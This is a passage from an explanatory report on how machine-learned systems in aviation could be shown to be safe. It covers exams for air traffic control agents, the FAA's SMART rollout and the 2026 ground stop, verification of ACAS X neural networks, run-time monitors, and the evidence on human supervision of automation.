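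Carvell and colleagues checked whether instructors agree with one another. At least seven instructors graded each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by software agents. The average correlation between instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Instructors were as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees. This agreement is useful but far from perfect, so it makes sense to have an assessor weigh several reports instead of relying on one grade.

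The researchers also checked that moving the exam into the twin had not changed its difficulty. They took the instructions that trainees had given in the college's simulator and replayed them in the twin. On average, the aircraft were within about a quarter of a nautical mile sideways and 40 feet vertically of their original positions. In one of the three exercises, about 8 percent of aircraft strayed beyond the limits that instructors had suggested, 2.5 miles or 500 feet. The researchers examined those cases by hand to make sure no intended conflict had disappeared and no new one had arisen.

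### Why keeping aircraft apart was not enough

Both agents failed on safety even though they kept the aircraft apart. Falcon had no loss of separation in any exercise. An assessor wrote that Hawk maintained separation throughout, but listed one unsafe instruction and six failures to *ensure* separation. Controllers ensure separation by giving instructions that will keep two aircraft apart whatever the wind, the rate of climb or the pilot's reaction time.

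Suppose aircraft A is cruising at 30,000 feet. Aircraft B is level at 24,000 feet and wants to climb to 36,000. Their tracks cross at right angles, and at 450 knots each will reach the crossing point in four minutes. If B starts climbing now at 2,000 feet per minute, it will pass A's altitude after three minutes, while they are still more than 10 nautical miles apart. By the time they come within 5 nautical miles of each other, B will be just over 1,000 feet above A. The forecast shows no loss of separation, so a program that checks only the forecast could clear B to 36,000 feet.

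But if B is heavily loaded and climbs at 1,500 feet per minute, it will reach 30,000 feet exactly at the crossing point. The same happens if it climbs at the expected rate but the pilot starts a minute late. A controller trained by NATS would clear B only to 29,000 feet at first and let it climb further once the two had passed. B would then stay 1,000 feet below A however slowly it climbed, even if its radio failed. B would, however, spend a few minutes at a less efficient altitude.

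The two plans usually have the same outcome, because most aircraft climb roughly as expected. A test that counts only losses of separation would take a very long time to distinguish them. An exam lasts 90 minutes, and by the formula for failure-free tests, 90 minutes without a loss of separation rules out only rates above about two per hour. The examiners learned much more by asking whether each instruction would have been safe in other circumstances. They found seven faults in Hawk's control this way, although there were no losses of separation.

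This kind of judgement partly addresses the difficulty of testing for rare failures. It depends on instructors recognising a safe method, which may be harder when an agent's methods are unfamiliar. Falcon already controls traffic in ways that NATS does not teach, and a learned agent might use even less familiar methods.

### Learning agents in simulators

Researchers have also used deep reinforcement learning to train agents to resolve conflicts between aircraft. Carvell and colleagues think this work has had little practical effect because researchers simplify the task to suit the technique. For example, if simulated aircraft always respond at once and climb at the expected rate, an agent has no reason to learn safer instructions that allow for delays or slow climbs.

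A natural score for these agents is the share of conflicts they resolve without a loss of separation, but a high score can still allow many losses of separation. Suppose an agent resolves 99.9 percent of conflicts, and each aircraft meets one conflict per flight hour. Because two aircraft share each conflict, there is half a conflict per flight hour, and the agent loses separation once every 2,000 flight hours. Across the world's jets, that would be about 37,500 losses of separation a year.

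Most of these events would not be collisions. If the aircraft passed at distances spread evenly over the 5 miles and 1,000 feet of required separation, and collided whenever they passed within 200 feet sideways and 50 feet vertically, about one in 3,000 would collide. The collision rate per flight hour would be

$$0.5 \times 0.001 \times \frac{1}{3000} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-7},$$

which is more than 30 times the international target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ for collisions en route, before any help from collision avoidance equipment on board. To meet the target on these assumptions, the agent would have to resolve about 99.997 percent of conflicts. A developer could support that claim with 100,000 simulated conflicts and no failure, which is a modest amount of computing. The result would hold only for the conflicts and aircraft behaviour that the simulator produces.

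The score also does not penalise the fault for which Hawk and Falcon failed. An agent that sent B straight to 36,000 feet would get full credit every time B climbed as expected. Developers could add a penalty for such instructions to the reward, or vary climb rates and reaction times in the simulator so that risky instructions more often end badly. The twin already has an interface for training agents by reinforcement learning, and Bluebird's researchers intend to write numerical rewards and then have instructors judge the resulting behaviour.

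Bluebird uses language models in a supporting role, to turn researchers' descriptions of the traffic they want into scenarios for training other agents. A language model could also issue instructions and explain each one, but an examiner would have to judge the instruction rather than the explanation, as with driving models that give reasons.

According to Carvell and colleagues, EUROCONTROL's ARGOS has come closest to automating controllers' decisions. It is a prototype still in development and is not yet in operation. ARGOS relies on heuristics, which are practical rules for finding a good solution, rather than on current AI techniques, so conventional methods are ahead of learned ones in automating these decisions.

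### SMART and the evidence for it

The FAA's new flow-management tool, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), forecasts congestion and recommends routes and schedules. It uses about 200 data streams, including weather, airport capacity and controller staffing. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that in June 2026 the FAA awarded Air Space Intelligence, a software start-up, a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million for SMART and the wider system it belongs to. The article calls SMART's method predictive AI, which normally means learned models, but members of Congress were still asking in October which models it uses.

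Air Space Intelligence had already made a similar tool for flight dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers. Its chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that the new tool advises traffic managers, who plan the use of the airspace as a whole, and that they decide whether to follow the advice. Controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft. That would put SMART at about Level 1B in EASA's scheme, the level for tools that help people reach a decision.

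The FAA began using SMART on 21 September at the three main airports around Washington, D.C., and planned to evaluate it for 90 days. On 10 November, 50 days into that period, it extended the tool to all 22 US en route control centres. The agency said that SMART had by then helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*).

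Those savings come to 30 hours of flying and about 14,000 gallons of fuel, from fewer than four flights a day. A trial at three airports could not save much more, but the total is tiny compared with the scale of delays. TPR's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reported that nearly 7,000 American flights ran late on 12 November alone. The average saving may also overstate SMART's effect, because traffic managers might have rerouted some of the 180 flights without it, and a shorter route for one flight can delay another. The FAA could measure the effect by choosing at random which of SMART's suggestions to offer to traffic managers, then comparing delays across all the flights affected.

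Safety needs a different measure, because a bad plan causes harm by sending too many aircraft to one controller. The FAA could record how many aircraft SMART predicted for each sector and how many arrived, especially on stormy days. If SMART predicted 30 aircraft in an hour and 45 arrived, that error would matter more than several minutes saved elsewhere.

Members of Congress asked for this sort of evidence three times. In a letter of 9 October, published by Rep. Ocasio-Cortez's office (2026), House Democrats asked the FAA to pause SMART until it had answered their questions. They requested the signed record of SMART's safety risk analysis and the results of tests in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages. They also asked what would count as success in the 90-day evaluation, how the FAA records staff overrides of the tool, and whether the government had classified SMART as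 "high-impact" AI. White House guidance puts AI used in traffic control systems in that category, which requires testing before deployment, independent review and operator training.

On 13 October, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART and the wider system. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote to the FAA again. They said they had received no substantive evidence that the agency had properly validated the tool before extending it nationwide, and raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace. The controllers' union said at the launch that it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*.

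According to the government technology site MeriTalk, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told a House hearing on 1 December that the agency was still validating SMART with airlines. He said the FAA had extended it because airlines and others wanted to try it on routes outside the capital region. He described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport to divert, and said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around it. When Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks had shown that the tool was ready to expand, Bedford named none. He replied that a safety officer was working on the project and that SMART was separate from controllers' systems.

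Because of that separation, SMART cannot corrupt a controller's radar display if it crashes or produces nonsense. But a poor plan can still affect controllers through the traffic it sends them. Traffic managers can reject a bad recommendation, so the remaining risk depends partly on how well they check the tool's advice. SMART is a sensible use of a learned system because its benefits are easy to measure and its mistakes usually cause delays before anything worse. However, the FAA has not shown the public that it adequately measured either the benefits or the mistakes before the expansion.

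### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after SMART went nationwide, the FAA halted departures across the United States. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that instability spread through 17 of the 22 en route centres at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and that traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m. By 8 p.m. airlines had cancelled 5,000 flights and delayed more than 10,000. The FAA ruled out SMART as the cause, noting that the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

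Officials blamed work on the telecommunications network. According to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*, Bedford told the House that a technician from the contractor L3Harris had tried to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, in October and returned on 13 November to finish. A fault on the main fibre-optic line interfered with the router's configuration. The technician went ahead anyway, and the resulting traffic on a backup line overwhelmed parts of the network that carries radar data and communications.

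L3Harris, with a different emphasis, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and said a recent change from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told the Senate that the router was sound and that L3Harris had configured it wrongly, but he conceded that the FAA should have supervised the work better.

Bedford's account was preliminary, and the official inquiry had only just begun. On 2 December Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and to audit the FAA's oversight of the company. The two sides disagreed about whether L3Harris had handed over its network logs. Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* adds that a review by Cisco, which makes some of the routers, found that L3Harris had prolonged the disruption by being slow to detect the instability.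 None of these explanations involves machine learning. As in the British failure of 2023, conventional equipment failed under an unusual combination of conditions, and the effects spread far beyond the original fault.

### What carries over from the roads

During the ground stop, aircraft already in the air kept landing safely while departing flights waited at the gate. A robotaxi can usually stop within seconds when its software fails, but airspace takes hours to empty. If a learned controller failed, something else would have to take over every aircraft in its sector immediately.

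Ensuring separation between every pair of aircraft in a sector, the method that Hawk and Falcon failed to use, provides part of the missing fallback. Once a controller has done this, the aircraft can safely follow their last instructions until they approach the next sector, which takes about 13 minutes for an aircraft crossing 100 nautical miles at 450 knots. An agent that relies on forecasts and plans to correct them later leaves no such margin. In the example above, if the agent failed just after sending B to 36,000 feet, a replacement would have less than four minutes to notice a slow climb and act.

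In other respects, airspace is an easier environment than a street. Airlines file their routes in advance, and each aircraft's type and usual performance are on record. Pilots are trained and must follow controllers' instructions, and transponders report each aircraft's identity and altitude. When part of the airspace closes, staff can enter the boundary as data, so software does not have to recognise the closure from something like a row of cones, as a car does. Many of the unexpected situations that caused problems for Waymo's cars have no close equivalent at 35,000 feet, and Koopman's heavy tail of rare events may well be shorter there.

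Airspace is less orderly near airports, where helicopters and airliners can share the same low altitudes. A passenger jet and a military helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in January 2025, and 67 people died. Even at high altitude, a storm can move faster than forecast, or a transponder can fail or send the wrong altitude. The Bluebird exam does not cover checking the altitude that an arriving aircraft reports or handling aircraft without a working transponder. Examiners would have to add such cases before a pass could count as evidence about rare situations.

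## Can proofs and backup systems guarantee safety?

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tested. A backup system can limit the harm when a machine-learned component fails anyway. Airborne collision avoidance is a good case for examining both, because its inputs are a few numbers, such as height and speed, rather than camera images.

### How ACAS X computes its advice

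ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, takes its advice from a large table of numbers instead of if-then rules. For every situation, the table holds a score for each possible instruction, and the equipment issues the highest-scoring one. According to Katz and colleagues, the version for airliners describes a situation with much the same five quantities as the experimental VerticalCAS, including the height difference between the two aircraft and the previous instruction.

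The designers fill in the table by dynamic programming, working backwards from the moment when the aircraft would meet. Let $s$ be a situation and $a$ an instruction. The reward $r(s,a)$ is a large negative number for a collision and a small one for an alert, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that situation $s'$ comes next. The score is

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

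Suppose a collision loses 10,000 points and an alert loses 10. Just before the aircraft pass, the chance of a collision is 5 percent with no instruction and 0.1 percent if the pilot climbs. Silence scores −500 and climbing scores −20, so the equipment tells the pilot to climb. In a safer situation, the chances might be 0.05 and 0.01 percent. Silence then scores −5 and climbing −11, so the equipment gives no instruction. The calculation uses the better score from each situation to score the choices one step earlier, and repeats this until it reaches the start of the encounter.

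The probabilities come from a model in which the other aircraft accelerates at random and the pilot responds after a random delay. In a simplified example from Katz and colleagues, the best policy gives no instruction in some situations just before a collision, because neither a climb nor a descent could prevent it. Even a perfect copy of the table would therefore not prevent every collision.

### Compressing the table for drones

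The table is too large for current aircraft computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw output of the calculation at hundreds of gigabytes. The horizontal table for ACAS Xu, the variant for drones, exceeds 2 gigabytes even after thinning by a factor of about 180. A recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen trained neural networks to reproduce the table. They split the table into parts and trained a small network for each, so running the networks was as fast as looking up the original numbers. In simulation, the networks performed as well as the table. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes storing the table as binary decision diagrams instead, which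 are a compact way to represent logical functions. If a conventional method like this makes the table small enough, the system has no learned part to verify.

### Checking a property of a network

A network that performs well in simulation could still give a bad instruction in a situation the simulation never covered. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program of the same name that checks whether a property holds for every input in a range. According to Christensen and colleagues, researchers used it to prove ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks.

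A property of this kind might be that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone. Let $\rho$ be the distance in feet, $\theta$ the bearing of the other aircraft and $\psi$ its heading relative to the drone's. With illustrative limits, the property is

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\ \ |\theta| \le 3^\circ,\ \ |\psi - 180^\circ| \le 5^\circ \ \Rightarrow\ \max_{a \ne \text{clear}} Q_a(\rho,\theta,\psi) > Q_{\text{clear}}(\rho,\theta,\psi).$$

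A network with two neurons is enough to show how the check works. Its input $x$ is the distance to the other aircraft in nautical miles. Its output $m$ is the score for turning minus the score for "clear of conflict", so the property is that $m > 0$ whenever $0 \le x \le 1$. Each neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive input and turns a negative one into zero:

$$n_1 = \max(0,\ x-0.6), \quad n_2 = \max(0,\ x-0.65), \quad m = 1 - 24\,n_1 + 48\,n_2.$$

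If testers try every tenth of a mile from 0 to 1, $m$ is at least 1 each time, so the network passes all 11 tests. A verifier instead checks the combinations of on and off neurons, because the output follows a straight line within each combination.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Values of $x$ | Output $m$ | Can $m$ be zero or less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 to 0.6 | $1$ | No |
| On | Off | 0.6 to 0.65 | $15.4 - 24x$ | Yes, from about 0.642 |
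| On | On | 0.65 to 1 | $24x - 15.8$ | Yes, up to about 0.658 |
| Off | On | None | Not applicable | No |

The verifier returns a counterexample, such as $x = 0.65$, where $m = -0.2$. If retraining changes the weight of 24 to 16, the lowest value of $m$ is 0.2. The same check then proves the property for every distance up to a mile.

Each additional neuron can double the number of combinations. The horizontal networks that Christensen and colleagues built have 300 neurons in their hidden layers, which allows up to $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the program at first allows mismatches between a neuron's input and output, corrects them as it searches, and splits a neuron into "on" and "off" cases only when necessary. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier tools could,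 but the computation it needs still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

### From one decision to a whole encounter

Each instruction changes the situation in which the network makes its next decision, so a series of individually reasonable instructions could still end in a collision. Closed-loop verification therefore examines the network and the aircraft's motion together. One method, reachability analysis, has four steps:

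1. The analyst chooses a set of starting situations, such as all height differences between 200 and 300 feet.
2. The program finds every instruction that the network could give anywhere in that set.
3. It calculates every situation that could follow one second later.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the aircraft have passed. If the set never touches a collision, no encounter that starts in the original set and obeys the model can end in one.

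The program makes its sets slightly too large so that they leave nothing out. If it treats vertical speed as uncertain by 5 feet per second either way, the range of heights can grow by 10 feet each second, or 400 feet in 40 seconds. The set may then include a collision only because the program has combined a height from one encounter with a speed from another. Analysts can reduce these false alarms by starting with many smaller sets, but this takes more computing.

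Christensen and colleagues report that earlier researchers proved closed-loop properties for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, two simplified research versions of ACAS X. For an early ACAS Xu prototype, however, Bak and Tran described the network compression as "unsafe" in the title of a 2022 paper, which Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) cite in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*. Good simulation results and proofs about single decisions are therefore not enough to guarantee safety.

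These methods remain limited to small problems. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of tools for air-to-air collision avoidance, which found that no tool was both complete and able to handle large cases. Valentin and colleagues say that formal methods often need strong assumptions and struggle when a problem has many inputs. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) uses a network whose creators shrank each camera image to 8 by 16 pixels because they wanted to verify the network. The landing system of Valentin and colleagues takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, nearly 400 times as many.

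### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down, and that property may be wrong. Suppose an engineer requires a vertical collision-avoidance system to always give an instruction when a collision is imminent. A faithful copy of the ACAS X table could fail this check, because the best policy is sometimes to give no instruction when no manoeuvre would help. The engineer would have to exclude those situations, and a mistake in doing so could hide a real fault.

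A proof also depends on a model of the world. Suppose a proof rules out every collision provided that the pilot responds within five seconds and the other aircraft makes no violent manoeuvre. If one encounter in 10,000 breaks those conditions, the proof guarantees only that no more than one encounter in 10,000 ends in a collision. Showing that the risk is lower takes other evidence about the encounters that break the conditions.

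The difficulty is greater for systems that use cameras. "Never hit a pedestrian" is easy to write in terms of positions, as a requirement that the distance between the car and every pedestrian stay above zero. But the network receives pixels, and nobody can write down which possible images contain a pedestrian.

Researchers can prove something narrower. If the network $f$ detects a pedestrian in image $x_0$, they can check that it still does so when no pixel changes by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$:

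$$\max_i |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ f(x) = \text{pedestrian}.$$

This covers slight noise or a small change in brightness in one picture, but not the same person in a bright yellow coat.

### Storing the network's mistakes

Christensen and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty for collision avoidance because the table already contains the right answers. They train networks on the entire table, check every point, and store the right answers for the points a network gets wrong in a smaller table. In use, the software gives the stored answer if the current situation is in the smaller table and otherwise uses the network. They call this combination a safety net.

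| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored mistakes | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

A mebibyte (MiB) is slightly more than a megabyte, so both systems fit on a current flight computer. On a workstation, they produce a result in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, while ACAS X updates its advice about once a second.

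The developers have checked every point in the table, so the usual worry about rare situations does not apply at those points. They could do this only because dynamic programming had already produced the answers, and nobody has such a table for driving or for recognising a runway.

The guarantee no longer holds between those points. The software moves each real situation to the nearest point, whereas the original ACAS X design interpolates between points. HorizontalCAS uses 41 values for the bearing of the other aircraft. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding could misplace an aircraft 56,000 feet away by about 4,400 feet sideways. An earlier safety net by Damour and colleagues covered the space between points by using Reluplex and other tools to check whole boxes. It needed 304,000 boxes for one time setting and one pair of speeds.

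The real systems are also much larger. HorizontalCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points for each network instead of 53,792. If the networks still got 0.35 percent of the points wrong, storing one network's mistakes would take nearly 900 megabytes in the present format. A more compact format could reduce that to about 55 megabytes, but 40 networks would still need 2.2 gigabytes.

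A safety net also reproduces any fault in the original table, and the trial of ACAS X in normal service showed that even carefully tested logic can need changes.

### Run-time monitors and shared failures

Where nobody has a complete table of answers, designers can add a run-time monitor that switches control from the learned part to a simpler, trusted controller when a limit is crossed. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 64 metres to stop, plus 14 metres if the brakes take half a second to respond. The monitor could leave the learned planner in control while the next 78 metres are clear and apply the brakes otherwise. Engineers can verify this rule without understanding the planner.

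Suppose the learned part fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000. If the misses are independent of what caused the failure, a dangerous failure gets past the monitor once in 10 million hours. That rate would meet the American limit for hazardous failures of an aircraft system, but it is 100 times the limit for catastrophic ones.

The result is much worse if both parts fail in the same situations. Let $c$ be the share of the learned part's failures that happen where the monitor is certain to fail too. The combined rate per hour is

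$$10^{-4} \times \big(c + (1-c) \times 10^{-3}\big).$$

| Share of failures that also defeat the monitor ($c$) | One unprotected failure in |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 million hours |
| 1% | 910,000 hours |
| 10% | 99,000 hours |
| 100% | 10,000 hours |

If the braking monitor got its distances from the same camera network as the planner, $c$ could be large. If that network failed to detect a mattress, the monitor and the planner would both treat the road as clear. A separate radar would help if it could detect the mattress.

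To estimate how often the monitor misses a failure of the learned part, testers have to collect such failures. By the same reasoning used for failure-free hours, the monitor would have to catch about 300 in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that it misses no more than 1 percent. If the learned part fails once per 10,000 hours, that takes about 3 million hours. Showing that the monitor misses no more than one in 1,000 takes about 30 million.

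Designers also have to account for false alarms. If the monitor takes over needlessly once in 100 hours, and each takeover has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing an accident, these needless takeovers alone cause an average of one accident in 10 million hours. Making the monitor more sensitive could reduce safety by causing more of them.

### A monitor for landing by camera

Valentin and colleagues built a monitor that uses geometry to check a neural network. The network finds the four corners of a runway in an image and estimates how uncertain each position is. Because the runway's real dimensions are known, the software can calculate the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the corners. It then calculates where the corners should appear from there and rejects the result if the network placed them too far from those points.

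In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No possible aircraft position fitted all four corners, so the monitor rejected the result. The researchers then introduced the same error into predictions for their validation images, and the monitor's scores clearly separated the faulty predictions from the normal ones. This is good evidence that the monitor can detect one kind of artificial fault, but the researchers say the system needs further study on real-world images.

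Four corners provide eight numbers, and the aircraft's position and orientation account for six, so only two are left for checking. An error that looks like a change in the aircraft's position can therefore go undetected. If the network shifted all the corners sideways together, for example, the result could resemble a correct view from slightly further to one side. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor gets worse at detecting faults as the errors become more correlated, and cannot detect them at all when the correlation is perfect. The monitor also uses the network's own uncertainty estimates, so it is less sensitive when those estimates are too high.

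### From a system target to a required accuracy

Engineers can also work backwards from a safety target to the accuracy a network needs. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) does this for an imagined system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The pilot still watches for signs, so a missed warning counts as a minor failure. The safety assessment allows the detector to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

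The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6. It therefore misses the sign when the network fails on 7 or more. If the network misses each image independently with probability $p$, the chance of missing the sign is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}.$$

This equals the target when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which brings the chance down to about 5 in 100,000. He calculates that developers would need at least 26,393 independent test images to estimate the network's error closely enough.

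As with the detector that examines five images of an aircraft, the result depends on errors being independent from one image to the next, but successive images of a sign are very similar. If one sign in 1,000 is too faded for the network ever to recognise, the system misses at least five times as many signs as the target allows.

Pai argues that the independence assumption is acceptable for setting the requirement but not for checking that the finished system meets it. Developers therefore have to test the system on realistic sequences of images. His calculation also leaves out false alarms, such as warnings about signs that are not there.

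### A runway system at the highest assurance level

In a study published in July 2026, Paul and colleagues, engineers at GE companies, tried to build a safety argument for a much more critical system. Their hypothetical system keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. For research purposes, they assigned it assurance level A, which applies when a failure could be catastrophic. The FAA sponsored the study, but it is not FAA policy.

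They organised the argument around three properties that the FAA and NASA are considering as another way to approve unusual software:

- Intent means that the written requirements correctly and completely describe what people want the system to do.
- Correctness means that the system meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity means that anything in the system beyond those requirements does no unacceptable harm.

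It is difficult to show innocuity for a neural network, meaning that the parts it does not require are harmless, because engineers cannot separate those parts from the required ones. Paul and colleagues instead list the ways the network could contribute to an accident and write a requirement to address each one. They accept that a network will sometimes be wrong about an ordinary image it has not processed before, and that nothing inside that part of the system can catch the error.

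They therefore use three cameras, each with its own network, and have the flight management system compare the results. It must announce a failure if all three disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. This rule would miss an error shared by two or all three networks, and networks trained on similar images could well share errors. One version of the system also has no human supervisor to respond to the announcement, which would not itself steer the aircraft.

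The network in the study learned from 179,327 simulated images of a single runway. Its squared error was four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions. A version trained only on morning images had an error about 45 times as large at night as in the morning, an example of distribution shift.

Paul and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show, but do not supply the evidence. They leave open how to recognise abnormal images, how to test whether data represent complex conditions and how to detect when a network fails in use. They also do not know how to give a network a failure probability like the ones engineers use for ordinary sensors. Without one, nobody can say how close the system comes to the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

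### Evidence that would settle the question

For collision avoidance, developers would need a closed-loop proof that covers the full-size system, all permitted speeds and realistic pilot delays. They would also need to check the proof's assumptions against recorded encounters. If 3 million independent encounters all satisfied the assumptions, developers could be 95 percent confident that at most about one encounter in a million violates them.

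For systems that use cameras, the most important missing number is the share of the learned part's failures that the monitor misses. Developers could publish each known failure, its cause and whether the monitor caught it. An independent team could also look for conditions that make both the learned part and the monitor fail, such as low sun on a wet runway. If the team quickly found several common conditions of this kind, nobody should multiply the two failure rates as if the failures were independent.

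## Can a human supervisor catch the machine's mistakes?

Developers and regulators usually defend learned tools in air traffic control by saying that a person makes the final decision. MeriTalk reported that FAA administrator Bryan Bedford defended SMART this way at a House hearing in December 2026. The lower European levels depend on the same assurance, and Pai could treat a missed "No Entry" sign as a minor failure only because a pilot was also watching for signs. These arguments all depend on how often the person catches errors, but they seldom include that rate.

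### What a supervisor has to do

A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, have time to correct it and still know how to do the task by hand. If she manages each of these nine times in ten, she catches $0.9^4$, or about 66 percent, of the machine's errors. If she became perfect at one of them, she would still catch only about 73 percent.

Errors are harder to notice when the tool is good. Suppose a tool gives a controller 200 recommendations per shift and one in 10,000 is dangerous. She will see a dangerous one every 50 shifts on average, or about every three months. If engineers make the tool ten times better, that becomes every 500 shifts, or more than two years. Long runs of correct advice give her little reason to keep checking, and psychologists call the resulting over-reliance complacency. A related problem is maintaining vigilance, the ability to keep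 watching for a rare event over a long period.

The data that causes the tool's error can also mislead the controller. If an aircraft's transponder reports the wrong altitude, the controller and the tool both work from the wrong number.

Learned tools may make errors harder to understand as well as to notice. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, cite the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who argues that more intelligent AI is also more obscure, so people are less able to tell when to rely on it.

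### What happens when automation fails

Some experiments suggest that people stay more alert if they keep part of the task. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with two degrees of automation in a simulated weapons task. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target but the pilot decided whether to fire. Participants responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation.

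Research on drivers who supervise partly automated cars is less consistent. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe some studies that found drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on, and others that did not. They also describe mixed findings on whether supervising takes as much mental effort as driving.

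The best-known general result comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which found that more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens performance when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder, and they defend their meta-analysis in a later reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

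The researchers ranked the systems in each experiment by how much they automated and correlated that ranking with how well people performed. A correlation of 1 means performance always improved with more automation, and −1 means it always got worse.

| Performance measured | All available experiments | Experiments that compared help with information and help with choosing an action |
|---|---|---|
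| While the automation worked | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| By hand, after it broke down | −0.34 | −0.90 |

The last column suggests that people become much more vulnerable once software starts choosing actions for them. In EASA's scheme, that change comes roughly between Levels 1A and 1B, although a person still makes every decision at 1B. A tool classed only as assistance could therefore still weaken the controller's ability to take over.

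The figure of −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments, so it is less reliable than it looks. The correlations also show the direction of the effect but not its size, so a regulator cannot use them to estimate how many more errors to expect. Most of the experiments used students, and only three used experts in realistic simulations. In the takeover tests, the automation failed completely, which is easier to notice than one plausible but wrong recommendation.

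### Whether the effect holds for experts

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) challenged the result with an experiment in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The participants were licensed operators doing realistic tasks, which makes them a closer match for air traffic controllers than students are. A computer system helped crews through test procedures at four levels of automation, from manual to extensive. With more automation, the crews handled a plant fault no worse, and their measured awareness of the situation improved.

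Wickens and colleagues replied that this experiment did not test their claim. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when automated help is missing or wrong, but in this experiment a valve failed to close while the computer system helping the crew kept working. Good help with a faulty valve might well improve performance. The awareness test measured whether operators knew which measurements were important, but not whether they knew the current values. Operators' own ratings also suggested that they felt less involved as automation increased.

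They also questioned whether eight crews in each condition were enough to detect a difference. Suppose more automation raised a crew's chance of mishandling the fault from 10 to 30 percent. Eight crews would then average 2.4 failures instead of 0.8. Random variation could easily obscure a difference that small.

The reply shows that the nuclear experiment did not refute the lumberjack effect, but it doesn't show that the effect holds for experts. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis included few studies of real operators in complex work, and call the question open. Jamieson and Skraaning also argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should be wary of predicting expert performance from laboratory data.

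There is even less evidence on controllers who receive advice from learned systems. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) presented an experiment with an imperfect tool for resolving air traffic conflicts and linked it to the benefits of transparency, which lets users see what the tool is doing and why. Transparency could help with the error that Hawk and Falcon made. If a tool displayed "assumes a climb of 2,000 feet per minute" beside its advice, a controller who knew the aircraft was heavy could reject the plan.

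Stroeve and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no AI system with a medium level of automation was yet in use in aviation operations. Their example, an assistant that helps controllers sequence aircraft, is still a research project, and they describe the lessons from it as qualitative. Regulators therefore have to judge human supervision of such tools without any record of how it works in service.

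### How much time a controller has

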